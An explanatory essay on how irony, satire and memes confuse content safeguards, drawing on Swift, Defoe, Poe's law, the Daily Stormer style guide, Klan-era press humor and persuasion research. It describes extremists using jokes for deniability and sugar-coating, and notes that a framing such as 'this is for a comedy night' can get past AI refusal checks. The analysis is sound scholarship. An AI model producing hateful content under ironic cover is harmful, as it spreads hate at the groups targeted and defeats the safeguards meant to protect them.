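# Humor and irony as a way past AI content safeguards

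## What do irony, satire and memes do to the meaning of a message?

Social media companies and AI developers limit hateful and manipulative material with safeguards such as automated filters, human reviewers, and AI models trained to refuse to produce it. These safeguards all depend on working out what a message means, and humor makes that harder because a joke's words often differ from its point. A hateful slogan can get through as a cartoon, and a comedian who imitates a bigot to ridicule bigotry can have the post removed. Writers faced both problems centuries before automated filters existed.

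Irony is saying something while signaling that one means something else, often the opposite. When someone walks into a downpour and remarks on the lovely weather, the rain is the signal. *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984) describes the ironic speaker as pretending to be a person with poor judgment talking to an uninitiated audience, and intending the real audience to discover the pretense. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, a study of sexism in Spanish-language videos, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) class sarcasm as the kind of irony that expresses an openly critical attitude toward a person or an event. Saying "Great parking" to a driver straddling two spaces would be sarcastic in this sense.

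Satire is humor that criticizes a person, group or institution through exaggeration, imitation or ridicule. It often uses irony but doesn't have to. A caricature of a politician with enormous ears exaggerates a feature rather than meaning the opposite of what it shows, and viewers allow for the exaggeration. Parody imitates a recognizable voice, work or genre, usually exaggerating its worst habits, so the author criticizes the target in words that sound like the target's own.

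A meme is an image, video or phrase that people widely copy and alter, and understanding it depends on knowing earlier versions. In one familiar example, a cartoon dog sits in a burning room and says, "This is fine." People post it to comment on things the picture doesn't show, such as their exams or their government. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI models handle visual jokes, points out that a model can identify a burning house and still miss the metaphor, the target or the punchline.

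*Wayne C. Booth. A Rhetoric of Irony, (1974)*, a University of Waterloo summary of the literary critic's book, describes four steps by which a reader works out what an ironic statement means. The reader rejects the literal meaning because it clashes with something they know, tries out other explanations (perhaps the author is mad or careless), decides what the author probably knows and believes, and picks a new meaning that fits that decision. The third step distinguishes irony from metaphor. Readers don't need a theory of Shakespeare's beliefs to see that the world is not actually a stage, but they can't resolve an ironic sentence without a judgment about the person who wrote it. Missing the irony in a text is also more serious than missing an allegory, because a naive reader of allegory still gets something like the intended experience, while a naive reader of irony gets the wrong message.

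### "A Modest Proposal"

*A Modest Proposal* (1729), by the Anglo-Irish clergyman Jonathan Swift, is the standard example of satire in English literature. Its narrator is a sober economic planner with a scheme for relieving Irish poverty. He starts from 200,000 couples of childbearing age, then subtracts 30,000 who can support their children and 50,000 for miscarriages and early deaths, which leaves 120,000 poor children born each year. He would keep 20,000 of them for breeding and sell the other 100,000 as meat at the age of one. Each child costs two shillings to nurse and would sell for ten, so the mother would make a profit of eight. He also lists six advantages of the scheme, including more business for taverns and fewer Catholics.

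Swift's actual charge is that landlords and English policy are already consuming the Irish poor, and that nobody will try the decent remedies that exist. Booth listed five kinds of clue that a text is ironic: a direct warning from the author, an error too obvious to be accidental, facts that conflict within the work, a clash of styles, and a conflict between the beliefs on the page and those the author probably holds. Swift never warns the reader in his own voice, but the other four clues are there. The narrator cites a "grave Author" on diet, whom Swift's note identifies as Rabelais, a famously bawdy comic writer. He also cites Psalmanazar, a notorious impostor who had pretended to come from Formosa. He writes about infants in the language of bookkeeping and animal husbandry. He prices babies by the carcass but objects to eating adolescents, partly because people might find it "a little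 bordering upon Cruelty". Near the end he dismisses a list of other "expedients", such as taxing absentee landlords, buying Irish goods and teaching landlords some mercy, several of which Swift had seriously argued for elsewhere.

These cues only work on readers who recognize them. Someone who has never heard of Rabelais or Psalmanazar misses two, and someone who doesn't know Swift's other pamphlets misses the most informative one. Swift published the pamphlet anonymously in 1729, but a London reprint from that year named Dr. Swift on its title page, so two readers of the same words could have had quite different evidence about the author. A reader who had none of these cues would conclude that some official-sounding person favored killing children for revenue and disliked Catholics.

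Few people make that mistake, mainly because the scheme is too monstrous to take literally. Booth thought Swift meant all his readers to catch on after being fooled for a while. The irony was harder to detect in Daniel Defoe's *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, an anonymous 1702 pamphlet that demanded the harsh suppression of Protestants outside the Church of England. Defoe favored religious freedom, but he closely imitated real high-church preachers, and his speaker's demands were not far from theirs. Some readers welcomed the pamphlet as a genuine statement of their views. The government had Defoe arrested for seditious libel, and he stood in the pillory three times and spent about six months in prison. Scholars still dispute whether he meant readers to see through the pamphlet.

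### Poe's law

Defoe's difficulty is now known as Poe's law, after a comment posted in August 2005 on the forum christianforums.com. During an argument about creationism, one user told another that it was good he had included a winking face, since people might otherwise think he was serious. A user named Nathan Poe replied that without a smiley or some equally obvious sign of joking, it is "utterly impossible" to parody a creationist without some reader taking the parody as real. People have since extended the law to extreme views of any kind. Without a clear sign of the author's intent, some readers will take a parody of an extreme view as sincere.

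This statement of Poe's law is weaker than it sounds, because one mistaken reader is enough to make it true. In *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse* (2012), the philosopher Scott Aikin distinguishes several versions. The mildest is that parodies of religious extremism will regularly confuse some people, which is true of indirect speech in general. A stronger version is that for any such parody there is a sincere page somewhere that is just as extreme. It follows that if a page has no overt cue, readers cannot tell from its content whether it is parody or sincere, and this version matters most for safeguards. Aikin does not argue that these claims are true, only that people who invoke the law commit themselves to something like them. The strong versions are surely too strong as universal laws (Swift's pamphlet is a counterexample of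 sorts), but they do describe some discourse, where sincere opinion is already as extreme as the exaggeration.

Aikin's main case is Landover Baptist, a website that parodies American fundamentalists. The mail it publishes comes mostly from people who thought it was real and wrote in to correct its theology. As Aikin notes, this sample is skewed because the owners have every reason to print letters from people who missed the joke. The confusion also runs the other way. When a site called Objective Ministries reported on a creationist science fair, with entries on topics such as the thermodynamics of hellfire, many commenters on a forum about hoaxes decided that the site itself was a hoax. Landover Baptist has also applied Poe's law to atheists, proposing that real atheist blogs are too extreme to distinguish from parodies of atheism. People on any side who regard their opponents as absurd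 will be bad at distinguishing them from parodists. Booth thought that readers have the most trouble detecting irony that mocks their own beliefs, which would explain why the letters to Landover came from believers.

Listeners assume sincerity unless something signals otherwise. In conversation that signal is often tone of voice, and online writers have invented substitutes like the winking face. The cues that indicate a message shouldn't be taken literally, such as a cartoon style or a parody label, make up its ironic frame, and much of that frame usually lies outside the message. On the parody site Landover Baptist, one cue is a link to a shop selling atheist T-shirts. When someone copies a single article into a chat group, readers there don't see the link, the site's name or its other articles. A screenshot of a post keeps the words but omits the author's history and the replies from people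 who got the joke. A copied meme keeps its picture, but a viewer who never saw the earlier versions may have only the literal image to interpret.

Professionals also mistake satire for fact. According to Fortune (2022), people have more than once republished stories from the satirical newspaper The Onion as true, including its 2012 report that Kim Jong-un was the sexiest man alive. The Onion nonetheless opposes compulsory labels. It sided with a man named Novak, who had parodied an Ohio police department online and was later acquitted of criminal charges. Weintraub's *Area Man Defends the Rights of Satirists* (2022) recounts that a federal appeals court considered the page hard to identify as parody because Novak had deleted comments that disclosed it. The Onion replied that parody works only if it plausibly mimics its original. Satirists therefore have an artistic reason to keep their cues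 faint, and faint cues are more easily lost when the work is copied.

### What each safeguard has to go on

Automated filters match or score content. Meta's *The challenge of detecting hate speech* (2022) describes tools that look for text and images identical to material the company has already removed, and that use reactions and comments to assess how similar a post is to other content. Such a filter can draw on some evidence about the setting as well as the post, but it has no direct evidence of what the author meant. Memes are especially difficult for it because a caption and a photograph that are each innocuous alone can attack a group when combined.

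A human reviewer has what the platform displays and what they already know. A reviewer who recognizes the meme, or follows the politics of the country it came from, can supply cues missing from the post, but someone from elsewhere may not be able to. Meta reports that idioms and nuances vary so widely between cultures, languages and regions that hate speech is especially difficult for its human teams as well as its technology. It adds that people sometimes repeat hateful words to raise awareness of them, or use them about themselves to reclaim them.

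A model trained to refuse certain requests has to accept or refuse before the joke is written. It can use only the request, the conversation so far and any instructions from the company that deployed it. A user can state a purpose ("this is for a comedy night"), but the model usually cannot check this. It also has no information about where the text will end up, and a clearly labeled parody can lose its label the first time someone copies it.

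All three safeguards can pass harmful content, which is a false negative, or block harmless content, which is a false positive. Researchers call it over-refusal when an AI model refuses a request it could have met without harm. They summarize a filter's errors with recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and that a filter flags 60 posts, 40 of them correctly. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%. It makes 10 false negatives and 20 false positives. A stricter setting might catch 48 of the harmful posts but flag 120, which raises recall to 96% and lowers precision to 40%. Suppose also that the 1,000 posts include 25 pieces of harmless satire, and that all 20 false positives at the original setting are among them. The filter's overall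 accuracy of 97% would then hide the fact that it wrongly flagged 80% of the satire.

Irony can lead a filter both to miss harmful messages and to block harmless ones. De Grazia and colleagues describe two videos that show how. In the first, a speaker solemnly concedes that men are the privileged sex, then complains that courts punish men more harshly than women. The opening words are feminist, but the message is the reverse. In the second, a speaker warns parents not to let a son play with dolls because people believe it might make him gay, but the speaker is mocking that belief. A filter that took both openings at face value would wrongly pass the first video and block the second.

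Detecting irony more reliably would help, but it would not show whether a message is sexist, because both sexist and non-sexist messages can be ironic. In their 828 videos, De Grazia and colleagues counted 10 cases of sexist irony and 23 of non-sexist irony. People also disagree about when irony is present. The study used two teams of trained annotators and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the YouTube clips, the teams scored 0.81 and 0.67 on whether a video was sexist, but only between roughly 0 and 0.18 on whether it contained either kind of irony. Only 15 irony labels won a majority vote across those 428 clips, and this kind of score tends to be low for rare labels, so the gap may somewhat overstate how much more the annotators disagreed about irony.

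Much of the trouble comes from two situations that can look identical on the screen. In the first, an author means the literal content but presents it as irony for cover. This is ironic propaganda when the message is political or hateful, and some extremists use it deliberately, posting in earnest and claiming to be joking if the criticism gets too loud. A safeguard that treats the post as a joke and allows it produces a false negative. In the second, an author means the opposite of the literal content but the cues fail to convey this, as they did for Defoe. If the safeguard also takes the text literally, the result is a false positive. Even if it recognizes the satire and allows it, later readers may adopt the literal message in earnest, as Defoe's did.

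A post can be harmful whether or not its author is sincere. Implicit hate attacks a group through stereotype, allusion or mockery, without slurs or explicit statements, and a person can produce it just to get a laugh. If a joke depends on a stereotype, the people it describes are still its target, whatever the teller believes.

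## Who uses jokes as cover for propaganda, and why?

Propagandists who use jokes as cover have good reason not to admit it in public, so a single post rarely proves that they are doing it. The best evidence is what they have told their own writers and followers.

### The Daily Stormer style guide

In December 2017, HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* published a 17-page guide for prospective writers at the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin. The site's system administrator had circulated it in a chat channel to recruit contributors, offering $14.88 an article, an in-joke that combines two numbers white supremacists use as code.

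Much of the guide covers grammar, spelling and formatting, but the rest is about winning people over. Anglin writes that the site's purpose is to spread nationalism and anti-Semitism "to the masses". He wanted an "outreach site" rather than a "movement site" for people who already agree, a distinction quoted in *Welcome to the Dark Side* (Sinokki, 2025), a philosophical study of humor and indoctrination. Writers were to assume that their readers were only just becoming aware of such ideas. Anglin said elsewhere that he aimed the content mainly at children.

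He tailors his instructions on tone to that audience. He reasons that most people dislike open, humorless hatred, so he tells writers to keep the tone light and make slurs sound half-joking. Readers who don't yet share the ideology shouldn't be able to tell whether the writer means it. He recommends putting the message into familiar memes, and compares humor to the cherry flavor in children's medicine. He also wants writers to dehumanize the site's targets until readers can laugh at their deaths, using jokes so that this aim isn't obvious to people it would put off. He writes that the irony is "obviously a ploy", and that he really does want to kill Jews.

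A site's instructions to its own writers are much better evidence of its intent than anything it tells the public. But the Daily Stormer's guide describes only one site's policy, and it doesn't show that using jokes as cover worked. HuffPost went too far in concluding that people who write this way always mean it, since a teenager who passes on a Daily Stormer meme may never have heard of the guide.

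Like Anglin, the American far-right broadcaster Nick Fuentes has explained why he uses irony. In a 2020 video, he said it gives "a lot of cover and plausible deniability" for his views, and named Holocaust denial as a subject that needed it. An NPR report carried by the Chicago station WBEZ in 2021 gives examples from his broadcasts. After questioning the Holocaust's death toll in one rant, he told *The Washington Post* that the rant had been a "lampoon". In another broadcast, he spent several minutes urging a viewer to hit his wife, then said he was kidding. In Germany, far-right activists circulated a "manual for media guerillas" in 2017. *Do You Want Meme War?*, by Bogerts and Fielitz, quotes its advice that people respond more strongly to images than to text, so images can carry the movement's narratives to the public. That passage is about images rather than jokes, but it shows the same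 deliberate planning.

### Deniability and sugar-coating

Humor serves two separate functions here, though people often describe both as hiding behind humor. The first is deniability, since a speaker who is challenged can claim to be "just joking". The second is sugar-coating, which means adding a reward, such as a laugh, to a message the audience might otherwise find repellent. Sinokki takes the term from an earlier philosophical analysis of the style guide. That analysis starts from the observation that a website full of racial slurs isn't meant to pass as non-racist. Its jokes make the racism more enjoyable, and laughing along gives readers a sense of belonging to a group. They come back for the fun and see the same few claims repeatedly.

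Sinokki also finds deniability in the guide, in its instruction that outsiders shouldn't be able to tell whether the writers are joking. The two readings are compatible, because the writers don't hide that they dislike Jews but leave it unclear whether they want Jews dead.

In *Humour and Hatred*, the social psychologist Michael Billig (2001) found a similar division on three joke websites whose operators sympathized with the Ku Klux Klan. One site carried a long legal disclaimer calling it a comedy site and denying that its makers were "real life racists". Another had an exit button for visitors who couldn't handle racism. Billig noticed that the disclaimers mainly denied encouraging violence, and that the longest one placed responsibility for any violence solely on whoever committed it. One page followed a mock dictionary entry about Black people with crime statistics and pseudo-biology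 that contained no jokes. A parody of an anatomical diagram had a note from its author underneath saying that it wasn't a joke.

Safeguards should miss different posts depending on which of the two functions the humor serves. An author who wants deniability needs the post to have an innocent reading, so the misses should be mostly implicit hate. *Pictured hate*, a 2025 chapter on derogatory memes on the messaging platform Telegram, supports this. It reports that well-known extremists often only imply their message in memes, and that memes get past both human and automated moderation because they are more open to interpretation than text. The German policy brief by Das NETTZ (2025) likewise argues that automated moderation can hardly supply the sensitivity needed to classify such humor. In a doubtful case, the most decisive evidence is likely to be what the post's author has written elsewhere.

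A sugar-coated post states its slurs and claims openly, so a filter that looks for them should catch it. A safeguard is more likely to miss it if it treats humor as a sign of harmlessness. A satire exception, a platform rule that allows satirical content the platform would otherwise remove, could have this effect if reviewers applied it to any post containing a joke. Safeguards that rely on users' complaints are also exposed. Schmid, Schulze and Drexel note in *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour* that even people with no stake in a dispute judge hateful content less negatively when humor accompanies it. Amused readers are presumably less likely to report it. Checking the author's history would add little, since the post already shows what the author thinks.

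### The Klan and its defenders in the press

People used jokes to deny political violence long before the internet. A handful of Confederate veterans, including Frank McCord, an editor of the local newspaper, started the Ku Klux Klan in Pulaski, Tennessee, in 1866. The paper printed menacing notices from a "Grand Cyclops". Pacific Standard's *The Birth of the Ku Klux Brand*, a review of a history by Elaine Frantz Parsons, recounts that McCord and his brother wrote these notices while pretending in print to know nothing about the group. In 1892 McCord defended the notices as written "solely for fun and sensational effect".

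Historians have mostly accepted that the Klan's founders only wanted amusement. Parsons (2016), in *Excerpt*, a passage from that history, warns that the evidence is thin, consisting mainly of recollections that former members wrote more than a decade later to celebrate the Klan. She thinks the first group probably didn't form for the direct purpose of racial conflict, but she concludes that the idea of violence was present from the beginning. Her evidence is a photograph from September 1866 that probably shows the founders with fiddles, a guitar and a banjo. The name on the back is "Midnight Rangers", and "rangers" then meant an informal militia.

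Between 1868 and 1872, Klan groups committed thousands of assaults and hundreds of murders, and comedy was part of some attacks. Klansmen spoke in ghostly voices or fake accents, wore party costumes or women's dresses, and then claimed that their victims had been frightened of ghosts. This made a reasonable fear of armed men look like a failure to get the joke. The victims were not so easily fooled, and a few identified their attackers because they recognized the dresses as belonging to the men's wives.

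Newspapers spread the joke to readers who had not seen the Klan themselves. In We're History's *Sympathy for the Ku-Klux*, Parsons describes how Democratic papers called the Klan a "humbug" and accused freed people of being scared by ghost stories. Parsons, who now publishes as Elaine Frantz, told NPR that pro-Klan editors joked about the group's acts "in order to be deniable". The same WBEZ report quotes John Christy, a Georgia congressman who insisted that the Klan didn't exist and testified that mischievous boys sometimes dressed up to scare Black people for fun. Even Republican papers that opposed the Klan often treated accounts of attacks skeptically, because their editors hated to look gullible. A moderator deciding whether to remove a supposed joke may have a similar worry.

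The defense lasted only while the facts were in doubt. Bunk's *The Ku Klux Klan and America's First "Fake News" Crisis* recounts that federal agents arrested Klansmen with their costumes and collected confessions, and that a congressional committee published thirteen volumes on the Klan in 1872. Some people still denied everything. But where denial had become difficult, apologists argued instead that the victims were dangerous and had deserved what happened to them, which suggests that many apologists had never cared much whether the stories were true.

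*Reading the Blackened Faces of the Ku-Klux Klan* (Frantz, 2025) argues that only a minority of Klan attackers wore spectacular costumes. Many just blackened their faces or wore no disguise. In Frantz's view, one of the greatest successes of the Klan's apologists was convincing people, including later historians, that the violence was bizarre and novel, when it closely resembled the ordinary racial violence around it.

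### Far-right memes on Telegram

The cases so far show what some propagandists intended. Finding out whether humor goes with a larger audience requires comparing many posts. In *Memes, humor, and the far right's strategic mainstreaming*, Schmid, Schulze and Drexel (2025) coded 1,200 memes by hand from German-language far-right Telegram channels in 2020 and 2021. They recorded whether each meme used humor, what kind it used, and its political content. That content ranged from hate speech, conspiracy theories and far-right narratives such as xenophobia to milder themes such as hostility to elites and praise for the meme maker's own group. They measured reach by views.

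Humor and the more implicit themes were more common than explicit extremism. Memes with extreme far-right narratives received fewer views than others, and so did memes with humor. The most common kinds of humor, aggressive humor and parody or satire, reduced a meme's reach when they appeared alone. But memes that combined humor with an extreme narrative reached significantly more people than memes with only one.

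Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is present. Suppose a meme with neither feature gets 1,000 views, one with humor alone gets 800, and one with an extreme narrative alone gets 700. If the two losses added up, a meme with both would get 500. If it got 900 instead, humor would be helping the extreme message, even though the meme would still get fewer views than one with neither feature. The finding can therefore hold even if racist jokes aren't the most popular posts on the channel.

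In Schmid and colleagues' coding, the far-right narratives that benefited from humor were explicit, so viewers could see the ideology along with the joke. That fits sugar-coating better than their own interpretation of the result, which is that extreme ideology was hiding behind seemingly harmless jokes. Deniability may still have played some part, since anyone who shares the meme can later dismiss it as a joke.

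The study offers limited evidence about getting past safeguards, because Telegram did little moderation. The researchers treat a high view count as a sign that the ideas are reaching the mainstream, but the channels were already far-right, so the views could come from existing supporters. View counts also don't measure approval, and finding out whether such memes change anyone's mind would require experiments.

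### Irony poisoning

Some observers worry more about the people telling the jokes than about the audience. They fear that people who repeat extreme views ironically may come to hold them, or lose track of which views are really theirs, an effect called "irony poisoning." *The New York Times* used the term in August 2018 in discussing Dirk Denkhaus, a German who had exchanged racist memes and Nazi greetings online before he tried to set fire to a house sheltering refugees. In 2022 the Canadian Anti-Hate Network, a monitoring group, accused the far-right organization Diagolon of deliberately using jokes and memes to produce this effect.

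Sinokki proposes a mechanism for the first part of such a drift. According to a common theory of humor, a joke works by combining two conflicting ways of interpreting a situation. In an extremist joke, one of them is the ideology. Anyone who gets the joke has therefore seen something as an extremist would, at least for a moment. Sinokki considers this ability a crucial first step toward accepting the ideology, but not acceptance itself.

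Opponents of an ideology can understand its jokes too. Readers of "A Modest Proposal" have to follow the planner's reasoning to see what is wrong with it, and they do so without coming to agree with him. Understanding the jokes therefore can't explain why some people drift toward an ideology and others don't. Sinokki attributes much of the difference to belonging. The Daily Stormer had busy comment sections and played on the grievances of young men, and Anglin encouraged readers to form local "book clubs" that would discuss Nazi ideology and practice fighting. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that tracks extremists, documented more than 30 of these clubs in 2016 and 2017.

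In individual cases, a person may instead have been sincere from the start and used irony as cover, or may have sought out racist jokes because of views they already held. Christian Secor, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, posted racist and antisemitic memes in 2020 and told a critic that he was using "post irony". Prosecutors charged him over the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and cited his support for Fuentes. His case could be irony poisoning, but deniability explains it at least as well.

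The public argument for irony poisoning still rests largely on single cases, which make it plausible but don't show how common it is. These cases become known because they end in violence or an arrest, and nobody has counted the people who traded the same jokes and then lost interest. A proper test would measure people's beliefs before they joined a joking community and again months later, and compare them with those of similar people who never joined.

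### Humor in other movements and against hate

Humor is not in itself a sign of extremism. Billig accepts that telling an ethnic joke doesn't prove that the teller hates the group, so he chose websites with open Klan sympathies. Research on jokes as propaganda has concentrated on the far right, and a study that samples only far-right channels can't show whether other movements joke less or differently.

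Mainstream politicians of opposing parties also use hostile humor. *Humour and conflict in the digital age* (Bricker and Godioli, 2025) summarizes Beer Prakken's study of 498 tweets and three campaign speeches by Donald Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Aggressive styles made up 92.3% of Trump's humor on Twitter and 71.7% of Ocasio-Cortez's, and both used jokes to brush off criticism. Aggressive humor isn't the same as hate speech, so a safeguard that treated ridicule as a warning sign would flag a lot of ordinary politics. Humor also serves as propaganda in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and governments now post their own memes.

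Deniability can protect people who have good reason to hide what they mean. Chinese internet users have long used Winnie the Pooh to refer to President Xi Jinping, so a post about him can pass as a remark about a cartoon bear. The microblogging site Weibo has banned references to the character. Fuentes described a similar technique, but his jokes protect Holocaust denial rather than mock a head of state. A moderator has to look at the message and its target to see that difference.

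Humor is also a form of counter-speech, which means answering hateful or false speech with more speech instead of removing it. Bricker and Godioli cite French stand-up comedians from Muslim backgrounds who make fun of themselves to undermine prejudice about Islam, though a filter may detect only the stereotype they repeat. They also cite an Estonian Facebook group that posts jokes and memes against conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Anastasiya Astapova and Maili Pilt, who studied the group, found that humor held it together and gave emotional support to members, such as medical professionals, who faced personal attacks. But its aggressive mockery risked deepening the hostility between the two sides, and the researchers suggest that gentler jokes that include the other side might be better at making people less defensive.

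## Does humor make a message more persuasive?

In experiments, humor makes a message only slightly more persuasive on average, and it affects what people learn more than what they believe. Andrew Anglin expected jokes to win over readers who would reject open hatred, which seems too optimistic if winning them over means changing their opinions. But most of this research used ordinary comedy and political satire rather than extremist propaganda, and a joke about a group can do harm without changing anyone's opinion of that group.

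### How jokes can help or weaken an argument

People who hear a claim they dislike tend to argue back in their heads by thinking of counterexamples or questioning the speaker's motives. Psychologists call this counterarguing, and a joke can interfere with it. Understanding the joke takes some effort, which may leave less attention for finding flaws in the claim. People also tend to like someone who makes them laugh, and they are less inclined to pick apart what that person says. An argument made with a joke may therefore meet less resistance than the same argument alone.

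But the joke also signals that the speaker isn't entirely serious. Listeners may decide that the message is only a joke and shouldn't affect their opinion, which researchers call message discounting. Unlike counterarguing, which involves finding a reason to think the claim is wrong, discounting may happen without the listener ever considering whether the claim is right. The claim can then stay in memory with nothing to refute it.

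An audience can also discount one part of a joke and accept another. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, discuss a joke that the American television host Conan O'Brien told in 2016. O'Brien reported that Donald Trump had fallen to second place in a national poll, then added that Trump still led among Germans of the 1930s. Viewers could dismiss the comparison as a joke and still learn the poll result. If the setup had included a false statistic, they might have believed that too.

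The tone of satire may affect how an audience responds. Scholars call gentle satire Horatian, after the Roman poet Horace, and harsh satire Juvenalian, after the poet Juvenal. Landreville, Young and Gilkerson tested whether gentle satire leads people to discount a message while harsh satire uses up the attention they would need to scrutinize it. They used animated cartoons in one study and material from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* in another. The type of satire affected how people processed the message and how closely they examined its arguments.

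### The sleeper effect

A joke's message might become more persuasive over time if people remember the argument but forget that they discounted it because it was a joke. Delayed persuasion of this kind, which can occur with any message people have a reason to discount, is called the sleeper effect. The idea came from research during the Second World War, in which the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues compared American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more after nine weeks than after five days.

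Hovland first thought that people forgot a message had come from an untrustworthy source. But in later experiments, participants still remembered the source weeks afterward, so he proposed that they remembered both the source and the message but no longer connected them. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues later argued that the message and the reason for discounting it both lose influence, but the reason loses it faster.

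Suppose an argument would move someone 10 points toward a position on a 100-point scale, but knowing that it is a joke moves them 10 points back. At first their opinion doesn't change. A month later, the argument still moves them 6 points, but knowing it was a joke moves them back only 2. They are now 4 points closer to the position without having heard anything new, although they would have moved further if they had taken the argument seriously from the start.

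*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets on people who received a message along with a reason to discount it. Over time, their agreement with the message rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). This very small rise can't be credited to the message, because agreement rose by the same amount among people who had received no message. Among people who had a reason to trust the message, agreement fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

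The effect did appear under certain conditions. The message had to be persuasive by itself, and the reason to discount it had to come after the message and be strong enough to cancel most of that persuasion at first. People also had to be able and motivated to think about the arguments, for instance because the topic affected them, they already knew about it, or they had seen the message several times. When the reason came last and the audience was able and motivated, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile of the original answers.

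Pratkanis and colleagues had reliably obtained the effect in a long series of experiments with similar conditions. Participants noted the important arguments, then learned the reason to discount them, and immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. In the 11 data sets where Kumkale and Albarracín could check, the effect was weaker when more people remembered the reason for discounting. Waiting longer did not strengthen the effect, presumably because people forget arguments too.

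Jokes probably don't meet these conditions often. In the pooled studies, the reason to discount a message was mostly an untrustworthy source or a disclaimer, not humor. Someone who watches a comedy show or opens a cartoon meme usually knows from the start that it is a joke, and someone scrolling past dozens of memes is unlikely to think hard about their arguments. The order fits better when a speaker seems to make a claim seriously and calls it a joke afterward, as Nick Fuentes did with his rant about the Holocaust. Listeners who accepted that excuse could later forget it but still remember the claim.

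This could also matter for parody labels. Kumkale and Albarracín found a rise of 0.22 when the reason for discounting was a disclaimer, but only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. However, the disclaimers always came after the message, so their position may explain much of the difference. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, draws on the same theory and reports that the warnings helped only briefly before political bias returned. A parody label might therefore work better above a post than below it, although these studies did not test parody labels. Forgetting is not the problem when someone copies a post without its label, because the new audience never had a reason to discount the message.

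### Experiments with Bill Maher and Chris Rock

Robin Nabi, a communication researcher, and her colleagues looked for both mechanisms in two studies published in 2007. In the first, 212 undergraduates each read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found a monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, process his words more closely and argue against them less. They were also more likely to discount what he said. These correlations don't show that humor caused any of the responses, since students who already liked Maher may have found him funnier.

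Readers processed the monologue closely, which counts against the idea that jokes work by distracting them. The researchers concluded that people may read a funny message carefully but not critically, then set it aside as irrelevant to their opinions.

In the second study, 204 undergraduates read one of four versions of a message criticizing the market's influence on medical research, based on Chris Rock's comedy. The versions differed in how funny they were and whether they were attributed to Rock. Students discounted the humorous versions more than the serious ones, although they processed both in similar depth. The comic text was no more persuasive than the serious one immediately afterward, but a week later it showed a sleeper effect, a delayed increase in persuasion.

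Memory may help explain this delayed result, since recall was about 62% in the humorous conditions and 39% in the serious ones. But the study doesn't closely match the conditions Kumkale and Albarracín identified, because the humor ran through the text instead of coming after it. The result also comes from one comedian's material and one sample of students, so it is weak evidence that jokes in general become more persuasive over time.

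The researchers also had trouble writing serious versions of satire for comparison. In one monologue, Maher argued that gun policy should be based on the guns that existed when the Founding Fathers were alive, which would let Americans carry muskets. Said seriously, this would just sound like a bad argument. If the researchers had replaced it with a better one, they would have changed the content as well as the tone, and any difference in persuasion could have come from either.

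### Results across many studies

Single experiments on humor have produced conflicting results, so pooled results are more informative. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies from various fields. The average correlation between humor and persuasion was small, at 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If half the people in a study received humor and everyone were ranked by how persuaded they were, a correlation of 0.13 would put about 55% of the humor group in the more persuaded half, compared with 45% of the other group.

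Humor correlated more strongly with knowledge (0.23) than with attitudes (0.12) or intentions (0.09). Humor may therefore help people take in a message more than it helps them agree with it. A moderate amount of humor was more persuasive than very little or a great deal. Jokes related to the message were more effective with people highly involved in the subject. Walter and colleagues found no support for a sleeper effect from humor, so the delayed effect of the Chris Rock text may be an exception.

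Small effects like these are common in persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reaches the conclusion in its title by reanalyzing many meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message. Humor seems to be a typical design choice, with a small average benefit that a propagandist couldn't count on in any particular case.

For satire, the answer depends on what researchers compare it with. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) pooled 70 results from 22,969 people. Some of the studies compared satirical news with control messages that contained no information or irrelevant information, and others compared it with regular news with similar content. People learned more from satire than from the control messages, but no more than from regular news. Compared with regular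 news, satire made people feel better and led them to discount the message more.

Burgers and Brugman found only limited evidence that satire was more persuasive overall. Its effects were stronger for Republicans than for other voters, for television than for online or print satire, and for satire that targeted people or groups. They were also stronger in student samples than in the general population, so experiments that rely on students may make satire look more persuasive than it is.

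In *From Punchlines to Punches*, Dobmeier, Brooks and colleagues (2023) combined 33 studies of political satire with 7,469 participants. They asked whether satire persuades people and whether gentle and harsh satire differ in how well they persuade. They found that political satire had no overall persuasive advantage.

The effect of ironic propaganda depends on what the audience would have seen without it. If a propagandist could publish either a joke or a plain statement, the evidence suggests little difference in how many people each would persuade. But if a safeguard would remove the plain statement and pass the joke, the audience would otherwise see nothing. The joke could then have more influence than the plain statement even if it is less persuasive, because people would see it.

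### Political memes

A meme has less room for argument than a monologue, and people may see many memes in a day. *The impact of political memes* (2023), by Galipeau, describes a longitudinal field experiment that showed some participants left-wing memes and others right-wing memes. Compared with a control group, neither group moved toward the politics of the memes. In an online discussion of the article, Galipeau added that people who felt close to a political party became more polarized when they saw memes that conflicted with their views, which suggests that they were defending beliefs that mattered to them.

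Another experiment, run online with American adults, had more mixed results. Memes about immigration affected opinions overall, but memes about gun control did not. On both issues, memes had a significant effect on people whose party agreed with the message and little effect on people whose party opposed it. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether hostile memes push committed partisans further away, but neither gives evidence that memes convert many opponents.

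In *From 'just jokes' to 'biased truth'*, Yeon, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested memes featuring politicians in an online experiment with 900 people. Participants found the memes funny and engaging, but the memes made political information seem less credible, as message discounting would predict. True information also seemed less credible, so a satirist who makes an accurate point in a meme may make that point easier to dismiss.

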